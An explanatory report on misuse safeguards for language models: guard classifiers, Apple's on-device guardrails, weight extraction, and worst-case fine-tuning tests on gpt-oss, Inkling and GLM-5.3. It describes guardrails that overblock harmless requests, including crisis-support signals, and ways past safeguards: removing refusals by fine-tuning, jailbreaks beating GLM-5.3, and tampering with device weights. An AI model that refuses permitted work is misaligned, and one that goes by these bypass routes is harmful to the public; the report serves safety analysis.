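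Better filters make the risk of weight theft more serious, because they let a company justify serving a more capable model, which is more useful to a thief. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not get elsewhere, and the company judged that it could offer the model to the public with the filters in place.

### Filters for other people to run

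Some developers publish guard models, classifiers that anyone can download and run alongside a language model. An early example, Meta's Llama Guard (December 2023), is a language model trained to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), most guard models learn a fixed list of broad categories, such as self-harm, that contain legitimate discussion as well as dangerous help. HaloGuard is an open-weight classifier that, like Anthropic's, learns from a written constitution, whose rules also protect legitimate contexts such as journalism, victim support and defensive analysis.

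OpenAI took a different approach in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models. Each time a model runs, the operator supplies a written policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) gives examples including a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews. The operator decides "how, if at all" to use the verdicts.

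Someone who has the weights and wants harmful answers will leave the guard out, so guards mainly protect people who reach an open-weight model through someone else's product. A company that builds a homework helper on such a model can keep the weights on its own servers, so pupils reach the model only through its software. The company then controls access to the model as Anthropic controls access to Claude. Its guard can stop a child from stumbling on instructions for self-harm and block requests from a user who wants something dangerous but lacks the skill to run a model alone.

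An operator willing to run a guard model still has to pay for it, and OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive to run. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, this kind of safety reasoning used up to 16 per cent of all computing. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can also be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. A probe might suit a small operator better, because anyone running open weights can read the model's activations, but someone would still have to train the probe for that particular model.

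People who want to defeat a published guard can also study it, whereas Sharma and colleagues left some details of their guard out of their paper for security. And the makers of a published guard can't repair the copies that other people run. Tse and colleagues observe that a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers adopt it, and the same is true of a guard.

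## Apple's on-device model: filters on hardware the user owns

Apple's small language model runs on the user's phone without contacting a server, so the weights and the filter are both on hardware the user owns. Apple can still repair the filter because it also makes the operating system, whereas a developer that publishes a filter for other people to run cannot repair their copies.

### The model and the layers around it

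Apple opened the model to app developers in 2025 through the Foundation Models framework, a set of functions that apps can call. *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), Apple's talk for those developers, describes a model of around 3 billion weights that Apple also uses for its own features, such as Writing Tools. Apple (2025) reports compressing the weights to 2 bits each, so 3 billion of them take up about 750 megabytes.

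An app sends the model two kinds of text. Instructions come from the app's developer and describe how the model should behave throughout a session, like the system prompt in a chat product. Prompts can come from the user. Apple trained the model to give instructions priority over prompts and tells developers never to put a user's words in the instructions, presumably because the model would then give those words the same priority.

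Apple's filters, which it calls guardrails, are separate models that check everything going into the language model, including the developer's instructions, as well as the answer. If either check flags something, the app receives an error instead of text, and its developer decides what to show the user.

Apple says carefully written instructions improve the answers but are "not bulletproof", and recommends several layers of protection. The guardrails come first and the instructions second. Third, the developer limits how much of the user's own text reaches the model, most strictly by offering a fixed list of prompts. The last layer depends on the app, such as an allergy warning in a recipe generator or a list of banned words in a trivia game.

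The talk compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a mistake gets through only if the holes line up. The holes may line up more often than chance would suggest, since an oddly worded prompt can confuse both the filter and the model. The app's developer controls every layer except the guardrails, so those layers do nothing against someone who writes their own app or uses the command-line tool Apple introduced with macOS 27. In Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026), an engineer types a question in the Mac's terminal and the model answers, with no third-party app in between.

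### Which filters an app developer can change

According to *SystemLanguageModel*, Apple's current documentation page for the on-device model, developers can choose a guardrails setting when creating the model. Besides the default, there is a permissive setting for apps that transform existing text. In the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, an Apple employee recommends this setting for summarising news articles and describes it as turning the guardrails off, but adds that it suits only some uses and that the model may still refuse. Those refusals would come from the weights, which the setting doesn't change.

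The permissive setting covers only plain text. Apple also offers guided generation, which forces the answer into a data format that the app can read, such as a list of names and dates. (This is unrelated to guided decoding, which steers a model towards safer text.) The default filters stay on during guided generation, whichever setting the developer chooses, as a developer testing iOS 27 explains in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*. The developer's app answers questions about snooker, and the filters kept blocking requests about the player Judd Trump. The permissive setting fixed this for ordinary sentences but not for the structured answers the app needed.

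Apple also lets apps use a larger model on its own servers, but developers can't adjust that model's guardrails, so Apple allows the loosest filtering on the weaker, on-device model. In October 2026, a developer complained on Apple's *Foundation Models* forum that the server model refused to extract basic facts from Wikipedia articles about sunken warships.

Anyone who can write a simple app can select the permissive setting. The on-device filter therefore protects against a determined user only as much as its loosest setting does. For plain text, the main remaining protection is the model's own training.

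Apple had practical reasons to offer a looser setting. During the 2025 test releases, developers complained that the guardrails rejected news stories about deaths and questions about purifying water at a campsite. In one release the model would not name the capital of France, though it answered the same question about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The next release fixed that. According to Apple's change log, *Foundation Models updates*, the company improved the guardrails in February 2026 to block harmless content less often, and its engineers promised further refinements with iOS 27.

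Overblocking can itself cause harm. In *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, the developer of an app that helps people cut down on social media writes that many of its users struggle with their mental health. The app asks the model whether a user seems to be in deep distress, so that it can show a crisis-support banner. The guardrails often block the model's response, so the app gets no signal to show the banner.

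### Why the filters mostly hold

An app that uses Apple's model never runs the sampling loop. It sends a request to a background process in the operating system, which generates the text and controls what the app gets back. The app is in much the same position as an API customer, although the model runs on the user's own phone. This separation is the main reason an ordinary app can't skip the default filters except where Apple permits it.

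Apple can also change the model and the filters through system updates. It lists three versions of the model so far, released with versions 26.0, 26.4 and 27.0 of its operating systems. But an update reaches a phone only when someone installs it, whereas a company that runs its model on servers can change it for everyone within a day.

To get unfiltered answers from the model, a phone's owner would have to change the phone's software or copy the weights and run them elsewhere. Apple defends against software changes mainly by locking the system. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) explain in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* that Apple's devices start from a sealed copy of the system software, which is read-only while the device runs. The device checks the seal at startup, so changes to the sealed files do not survive a restart.

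The seal works only if the device is unmodified. Agyemang and colleagues removed the protections on a virtual iPhone and changed 16 bytes in the weights of one small model, which flipped its prediction on seven of eight test inputs. They saw no check that would have caught the change while the system was running.

Sealing a file prevents people from changing it, but anyone who can read it can still copy it. Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 model files from Apple's systems, and about a third had readable weights with no encryption that the researchers' software could recognise. These were small models for single tasks, such as sorting text messages or predicting battery use, so they are only indirect evidence about the language model, which Apple may protect more carefully.

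The language model's weights may not be very secret. Apple offers developers a toolkit for training adapters, small sets of extra weights that teach the model new skills. Training an adapter involves computing with the model's own weights, so developers who use the toolkit presumably have some form of the model outside the phone. If so, Apple relies partly on its licence terms, as the developer of an open-weight model does.

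A single extraction could serve many people. Apple often ships identical files to different devices. Agyemang and colleagues compared 22 iPad model files of one type with the iPhone versions, and all 22 matched byte for byte. Apple's updates would not reach an extracted copy of the language model.

### Encryption, disguised weights and secure hardware

In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) extracted the image classifier from SafetyCore, an Android service that lets Google Messages blur nude pictures, and used it to make images that the classifier misjudged. Encryption makes a stored model harder to find and read, but the phone has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them. Guyomard and colleagues therefore conclude that encryption alone cannot protect the weights from someone with full control of the device.

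Secure hardware does not fully solve this. Many processors contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the rest of the device cannot read, even if an attacker controls the operating system. But these areas have too little memory and compute too slowly to run a whole language model. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, study the usual compromise, in which the secure area does the light work and sends the heavy multiplications to the ordinary graphics chip with the weights disguised.

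Suppose the secure area needs the product XW, where X is the data and W a table of weights. It can add a table of secret numbers R to the weights and give the graphics chip W + R. The chip returns

X(W + R) = XW + XR,

and the secure area subtracts XR to get its answer. If every number in R is random, the chip learns almost nothing about W. But computing XR then takes as much work as computing XW, and the secure area might as well have done the original multiplication itself.

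Designers therefore choose an R with a simple structure, which requires less computation but also hides less. If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, and R is the product of two narrow tables with 10 columns each, computing XR takes about one-hundredth of the work.

Zhou and colleagues show that the disguises in several published schemes are combinations of four simple operations, and that all of these combinations leave some of the original structure visible. Their attack built close working copies of models that earlier schemes protected, including three schemes from leading conferences in 2025. They then added two new operations, which on average reduced the copies' accuracy to about what an attacker could achieve without seeing the weights. They tested the stronger scheme only against their existing attack, without adapting it to the new scheme, and do not claim that the scheme is secure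 in general.

This research is meant to protect a company's investment in a model. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who already has the public model the company started from and wants the company's private fine-tuning. Someone looking for an unfiltered model could use the public one.

Hiding the weights would not stop a phone's owner from bypassing a filter either. The attacker in this research can send the protected model any request. An owner who could do the same would get unfiltered answers without seeing the weights. To prevent that, the vendor would also have to run the filter inside the secure area and release only answers that passed it.

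### Open-weight models bundled in an app

An app developer who finds Apple's guardrails too strict can use a different model. One developer in the 2025 thread considered falling back on a downloaded model whenever the guardrails raised an error. Apple has since made this easier. Its *Foundation Models* documentation explains how to run an open-source model on the device through the same framework, and its engineers say the rest of the app's code stays the same. The guardrails setting is part of Apple's own model, so a developer who uses another one presumably has to supply a filter as well.

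*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes an input filter for such apps that decides whether each prompt should reach the language model. The filter has about 15 million weights, one two-hundredth as many as Apple's model. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help make a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, then trained seven kinds of classifier on it. The best one sorted 97.75 per cent of the questions correctly.

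The researchers then tested the filter on Android phones with seven small open-weight models, using 170 harmful requests from two public collections, asked plainly and through two kinds of jailbreak. Three of the models gave valid answers to more than 80 per cent of the plain requests. The filter cut the number of unsafe answers by 87 per cent on average. It judged 94 per cent of prompts correctly, about 4 points behind the best of the much larger guard models they compared it with. It added about 135 milliseconds of delay on average, which few users would notice.

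The test prompts were all harmful, so the 94 per cent figure does not measure how often the filter blocks harmless questions. The best evidence on that is the researchers' own question set, where the filter misclassified about one in 44 questions, counting both harmless questions it blocked and harmful ones it allowed. The filter also does not check the model's answer, so it would let through a harmless-looking prompt that produces a harmful answer. Apple's guardrails might catch that answer.

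Nakka and colleagues designed the filter partly for people who download a bad model by accident. Models usually need compressing to fit on a phone, and other researchers have shown that an attacker can alter a model so that it behaves well until someone compresses it. A user who downloaded such a model might not know that compressing it had disabled its trained-in safeguards. The filter would still work because it has its own weights, so in this case a runtime control protects people better than safeguards in the model's weights do.

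Like other published guards, the filter does not stop someone who wants harmful answers, because they can run the same open-weight model in another program. Someone who wanted to run Apple's model without its filters would first have to obtain the weights.

### Why a small model lowers the stakes

Few people have much reason to bypass the filters, because the model is limited. Apple's staff tell developers not to rely on it for arithmetic, computer code or facts. When they asked it for popular bagels, its list described a plain bagel as having a pile of toppings. They contrast its 3 billion weights with the hundreds of billions in the models behind services like ChatGPT.

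The developer with the shipwreck articles also tried the on-device model with the permissive setting. It never refused, but it made up facts about the wrecks. Someone who used such a model to plan something dangerous would get unreliable answers.

People can also download open-weight models of similar quality. In 2025, human graders preferred Apple's model to Qwen-2.5-3B and found it competitive in English with Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. An extracted copy would therefore add little risk beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. The filters matter more for ordinary users, since even a weak model can write abuse or say something cruel to a person in distress.

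On-device models are improving. In June 2026 Apple introduced a new 3-billion-weight model. Graders preferred its answers to the old model's on 45.6 per cent of prompts and preferred the old model's on 23.3 per cent. Apple also introduced a 20-billion-weight model for its most powerful devices. The device keeps all the weights in storage and loads only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request, so the whole model no longer has to fit in working memory. If a vendor puts a model on phones that is more dangerous than any people can download, the phone's protections on the model will matter much more than they do now.

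## gpt-oss and Inkling: testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

Apple can replace the filters on its phones with a system update, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't update the copies people have downloaded. It therefore has to work out before release what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards. OpenAI and Thinking Machines each tried to do this with a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which they removed the safeguards from their own models before release and measured what the models could then do.

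### What OpenAI gave up by releasing gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger one fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that a determined attacker could fine-tune away the refusals or train the models for harm, and that it could not then add protections or revoke access. It also would not see misuse of copies that people host themselves, because it does not receive what they type, according to an OpenAI help page.

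OpenAI told businesses building on the gpt-oss models that they might need to add safeguards to match those in its own products. For example, gpt-oss writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning can contain text that breaks OpenAI's policies, so an operator has to filter or summarise it before showing it to anyone. OpenAI chose not to train the reasoning to look acceptable because a model trained that way might learn to hide misbehaviour.

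Safety prompts may also work less well on gpt-oss than on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. When a user's message conflicted with the system prompt, both gpt-oss models followed the system prompt less reliably than o4-mini did. Their trained-in refusals, however, withstood known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini's.

### The assumed attacker

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI object that attackers can change the model before using it. They instead tried to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to the worrying level and a little more training seemed unlikely to get it there.

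Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The budget is generous, since training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. An attacker with that much money might be able to rent the hardware for a comparable training run, so they mainly lack the expertise to build such a model. Wallace and colleagues also used OpenAI's own best training methods, which few attackers could match.

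Further training cut refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly zero without lowering the model's score on a test of hard science questions. The researchers then trained it further in each of the two fields. They have not released the altered models.

### Biology: close to o3, and to other open models

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it would give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. It had judged o3, a closed model, to be below that level. So if gpt-oss still trailed o3 after researchers had tried to make it as dangerous as they could, it was presumably below High too. The margin was small, since OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent, launched less than three weeks before gpt-oss, as High.

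The researchers used four tests of their own and compared the results with those of o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | Within the margin of error of all three |
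| Multiple choice on know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | Below | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

The long-answer test best shows why a developer should test a model with its safeguards removed. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. Without the refusals and with the extra training, it beat the experts. Testing only the released version would not have revealed how much the model could help.

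SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a web browser.

The comparison with other open models makes gpt-oss look further ahead than it was. Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to fine-tune the other models and ran them without web browsing in the four tests in the table. The same training would probably have raised the other models' scores.

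Some of the differences are also too small to mean much. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, which scored one point above o3 on the know-how test. In the model card, which covers the release version, o3 scores higher, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the gap at 1.2 points. The best open and closed models were all within five points of the experts on that test, so most of the evidence that they fell short of experts came from the two protocol tests.

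### Cybersecurity: little to unlock

Fine-tuning improved hacking ability much less. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on professional-level puzzles from hacking competitions by less than the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. No model could break into any of five simulated networks unaided.

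Most of the failures came from the model misjudging time limits, using its tools clumsily and giving up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking. The model had already received a lot of general training on this kind of work, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that specialist training added so little.

An attacker can also keep trying. The researchers estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach 75 per cent on the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own machines, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably get noticed.

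These results are already dated. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026 some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen since it began testing. The open-weight GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that June, performed about as well on the institute's narrow cyber tasks as a closed model from February.

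"Worst case" is also a strong name for the test, which measured how far one very capable team got before the release date. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short of the model's full ability, including small training sets and simple tools. Other people can spend years looking for better ways to use the same weights. OpenAI later relied on the result again for gpt-oss-safeguard, reasoning that it had trained those guard models from gpt-oss without adding any biology or cybersecurity data.

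### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to check the method before release. One of them, METR (2025), which evaluates what AI models can do, published its own account. METR had reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an earlier draft, but it says it changed none of its conclusions.

METR made 17 recommendations to OpenAI, which wanted only ones it could carry out within 14 working days. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table lists eight. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent recommendations and part of the sixth. Some of the recommendations clearly improved the testing. OpenAI corrected a version of the published-protocols test that had overstated the models' scores, and added training data on spotting errors in protocols, where the model was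 weakest.

OpenAI only partly met one recommendation, which was to state clearly what makes a model High. It replied that it decides by weighing all the evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

This gap is serious because the safety case depends on o3 being below High. METR points out that o3 beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but the one on published protocols. If OpenAI had not required that test, o3 might have counted as High, and a model that came close to o3 would have looked much less safe to release. Another reviewer recommended dropping the test, saying it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it gave information that the other tests did not.

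METR was not asked whether OpenAI should release the weights. It was also not asked to consider attackers, or even well-meaning companies, with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own research and then publishes the result. Someone with bad intentions could download that version without needing a million-dollar budget.

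### Inkling

Thinking Machines, the company led by Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, the model has 975 billion weights, of which about 41 billion are active at a time. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company is focusing more on customers who want to customise a model than on topping the benchmarks. The company therefore expects its users to fine-tune the model.

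Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* draws the same conclusion as OpenAI, more bluntly. The company says refusals are not "a durable safeguard" in an open-weight release because anyone can remove a model's safety training. It tested Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, in three ways.

The company's own staff ran tests on dangerous knowledge, direct requests for harmful content, and harmful prompts with innocent look-alikes in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests on weapons and hacking. It found that the altered models provided no new help and remained comparable to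 existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines published less evidence than OpenAI did. Its post gives no scores, and Willison found Inkling's model card much shorter than he expects from American laboratories. As the company describes it, the fine-tuning study also removed the models' refusals without training them further in biology or hacking. That may make little difference for hacking, where OpenAI's extra training achieved almost nothing. In biology, OpenAI got its gains from removing refusals and from training the model to use a web browser, so a test that only removes refusals might miss part of what an attacker could achieve. Thinking Machines also sells customisation, so further training in a specialist field is one of the most likely things its users will do.

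### Is a refusal any better than a filter?

Refusals offer about as little protection as an optional filter against an attacker with the resources that Wallace and colleagues assumed, because that attacker can remove them. The same is true for anyone who downloads a version with the refusals already removed.

But most people run a model as released, with its refusals intact. A small company that puts gpt-oss in an app and forgets to add filters still gives its customers a model that refuses most harmful requests.

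Not every open model has this protection. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology that could be used for good or harm, and that the model refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Someone with no technical skill can get help from GLM-5.2 on such tasks just by asking, unless whoever runs it has added a filter.

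Harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, but not a separate filter. It makes sense for an operator to use both. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights should count refusals as protection for ordinary users and assume that a determined attacker will face no refusals.

### The safety gap

How much that assumption changes the picture depends on what the model knows. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a study from FAR.AI, measured this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models ranged from half a billion weights to 405 billion. For each one the researchers estimated

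effective dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy.

Compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers. Accuracy is its score on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge. The two are multiplied together, and the safety gap is the difference in the result between the model without its safeguards and the model as released.

Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55 per cent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 per cent for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance changed enormously. The original models typically answered fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous requests, and the stripped ones answered up to 95 per cent. Taking 5 and 95 per cent for every model, the gap would be

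smallest: 0.55 × (0.95 − 0.05) ≈ 0.50

largest: 0.85 × (0.95 − 0.05) ≈ 0.77.

This probably understates the growth. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would score 25 per cent by guessing. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, 55 per cent accuracy means it knows about 40 per cent of them, and 85 per cent accuracy means it knows about 80 per cent. Using those figures, the gap doubles from 0.36 to 0.72.

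The released models showed almost none of this. For most of them, the product stayed below 0.05 at every size because refusals kept it low regardless of how much the model knew. A developer who tested only the released versions might have concluded that larger models were no more dangerous than smaller ones.

Removing the safeguards sometimes damaged the models. Some versions scored 10 to 30 points lower on ordinary trivia questions, but the loss was smaller in the larger models, and other versions lost almost nothing. The damage is too inconsistent for developers to rely on it as protection against misuse.

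Dombrowski and colleagues caution that they tested only two families of models, both with fairly basic safeguards. The accuracy questions are harmless, so the product overstates the danger if a model is worse at answering dangerous ones. There is no public set of truly dangerous questions with correct answers to check against, and publishing one would itself be a risk.

### Marginal risk, and how small steps add up

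Both companies decided to publish partly because similar models were already available. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement that people should judge openness by its marginal risk, meaning how much a release raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives such as closed models or other technology.

The argument for release is that if attackers can already download an equally useful model, withholding another protects hardly anybody and denies everyone its benefits. Thinking Machines mentions the winners of a US government contest in automated cyber defence, who fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. It also argues that without strong open models, a few laboratories would hold most of the expertise.

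OpenAI applied this reasoning alongside an absolute test, asking whether the fine-tuned gpt-oss reached High and whether its release would substantially advance the biological ability of open models. It answered no to both. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability.

The trouble is that each release becomes part of what the next one is measured against. Suppose that a model scoring 80 on some test would give real help to a novice making a weapon, and that the best open model scores 50. If every developer may publish a model up to 3 points better than the best one available, it takes

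(80 − 50) / 3 = 10

releases to reach 80. None of the ten developers has added more than 3 points, and each can say truthfully that its own release changed very little.

While OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, SecureBio compared the fine-tuned model with DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model at the time, and found gpt-oss generally ahead. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out. OpenAI added them to its own tests and concluded that gpt-oss no longer advanced the state of the art by much. The marginal risk of gpt-oss fell within weeks because the new models had raised the baseline, although gpt-oss was no less capable. When OpenAI published the weights, gpt-oss became part of the baseline too.

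Wallace and colleagues recommend looking at absolute risk as well, in case a series of releases gradually takes open models to High with no obvious jump. They also think even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. Tse and colleagues likewise hold that a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm a model could do later, and they call for explicit triggers for further evaluation.

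A second difficulty is deciding which alternatives to count. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, to estimate what someone could get from OpenAI's service by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. This treats o3 as though its safeguards did nothing, which may have been a fair approximation in 2025 but gets worse as filters improve. If a closed model's classifiers stop nearly everyone, as Anthropic's did in its bounty programme, an attacker can't get much from that model, and an open model of equal ability adds a good deal to what they can do. Other open-weight models are a better baseline for this purpose, although that baseline is the most likely to creep upwards.

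Thinking Machines relied more heavily than OpenAI on comparison with existing open models. It calls showing that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and says it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. But its stated conclusion is still about the difference from existing open models, and the company does not specify in its post a level of ability at which it would refuse to publish. It says its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier, and it favours widening access in stages.

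Casper and colleagues think it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond closed ones. They estimate that open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, if a closed model needs strong filters today, developers of open models will have to decide within about a year whether to release a similar model.

### How much testing is enough

Few developers have the resources to do what OpenAI did, and a small model that trails far behind the others may not need it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between how informative an evaluation is and how burdensome it is. A developer should first discard any test that is no more informative than an easier one. It can then start with lighter tests and move to more demanding ones if the scores are unclear, are bunched near the top, or suggest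 a higher risk. On the know-how test for gpt-oss, the best models scored within five points of the experts, which seems to justify a more demanding test. OpenAI did build one, the test on unpublished protocols, after reviewers raised doubts about the existing test.

Tse and colleagues would set the evaluation effort by comparing the model with the best closed ones. A model ahead of them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. A model on par with them would go through standard tests, and one well behind would need only a simplified evaluation.

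That saves small developers a lot of work, but the standard loosens as the best closed models improve. An open model well behind the best closed models of late 2026 could easily be stronger than o3, which OpenAI thought was close enough to the line to need careful testing. A rule based on absolute ability, such as a fixed score above which a developer must run a worst-case test, would not loosen in this way, but someone would have to choose the score and publish it. OpenAI has not done this for its own thresholds.

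Most developers have done far less than either company. Dombrowski and colleagues found in mid-2025 that Meta generally reported no figures for its Llama models' dangerous capabilities, Alibaba had published a brief safety evaluation of Qwen 2.5 with the safeguards in place, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations of its models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) sets out four evaluation approaches suited to open weights and checks 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none.

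## GLM-5.3: two weeks of controlled access, then public weights

A developer worried about what its model can do may also withhold the weights for a while and serve the model itself. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, did this in August 2026. For two weeks people could use GLM-5.3 only through Z.ai's software, and then the company published the weights.

### What Z.ai held back

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai had already published. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to post-training, the further training a developer gives a base model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the model practised in many simulated workspaces while a separate AI grader scored its attempts. Some tasks rewarded finding security flaws, and the model's ability to exploit flaws also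 grew, faster than Z.ai had expected.

| Z.ai's cybersecurity tests | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

These gains cast some doubt on worst-case fine-tuning tests. When OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training in hacking, its score rose by less than the margin of error. A year later, further training more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench. The two companies used different models and tests, but a developer that sees little change after modest fine-tuning can't conclude that more extensive fine-tuning would also have little effect.

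Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that day that the company planned to release it publicly in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. Z.ai opened its API on 19 August, according to TMTPost's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*, so other customers had the model for nine days before the weights came out.

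Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying a release of weights.

### What ended on 28 August

Z.ai put the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, on 28 August. The company had described several safeguards two weeks earlier, most of them runtime controls.

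| Control | While Z.ai had the only copy | For someone who downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing who may use the model | Partners first, then customers | Anyone with the hardware |
| Limiting the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users | Z.ai checks the user | Nobody checks |
| Screening risky requests | Runs on Z.ai's servers | Runs only if the downloader adds a filter |
| Monitoring the model's work | Z.ai can watch | Z.ai sees nothing |
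| Closing accounts or replacing the model | Z.ai can do both | Neither affects a downloaded copy |
| Training the model to reject malicious tasks | In the weights | Still in the weights, until someone removes it |

Z.ai can keep all of these controls on its own service, but it acknowledged when it announced the model that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the public weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

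The limit on sensitive functions could be misleading. A company can reserve a function of its service for verified users, but the hacking ability behind it is in the weights, which work the same way for everyone. To keep the public from using that ability after release, Z.ai would have had to train it out of the public version. The model card gives the same cybersecurity scores as the announcement, so either Z.ai didn't remove the ability or it didn't repeat the tests.

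That left the refusals, which were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison favours a company that keeps its weights, because a served Claude model can have classifiers around it as well as trained refusals. But someone planning an attack would choose between the same models, so the comparison is a fair guide to which would help them more.

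### What the delay could achieve

During the two weeks of controlled access, Z.ai could still retrain the model or cancel the release if a partner found a serious weakness. The model card doesn't show whether any partner did. It has no section on safeguards and reports no worst-case fine-tuning test, so outsiders can't tell what the partners tried or what result would have stopped the release.

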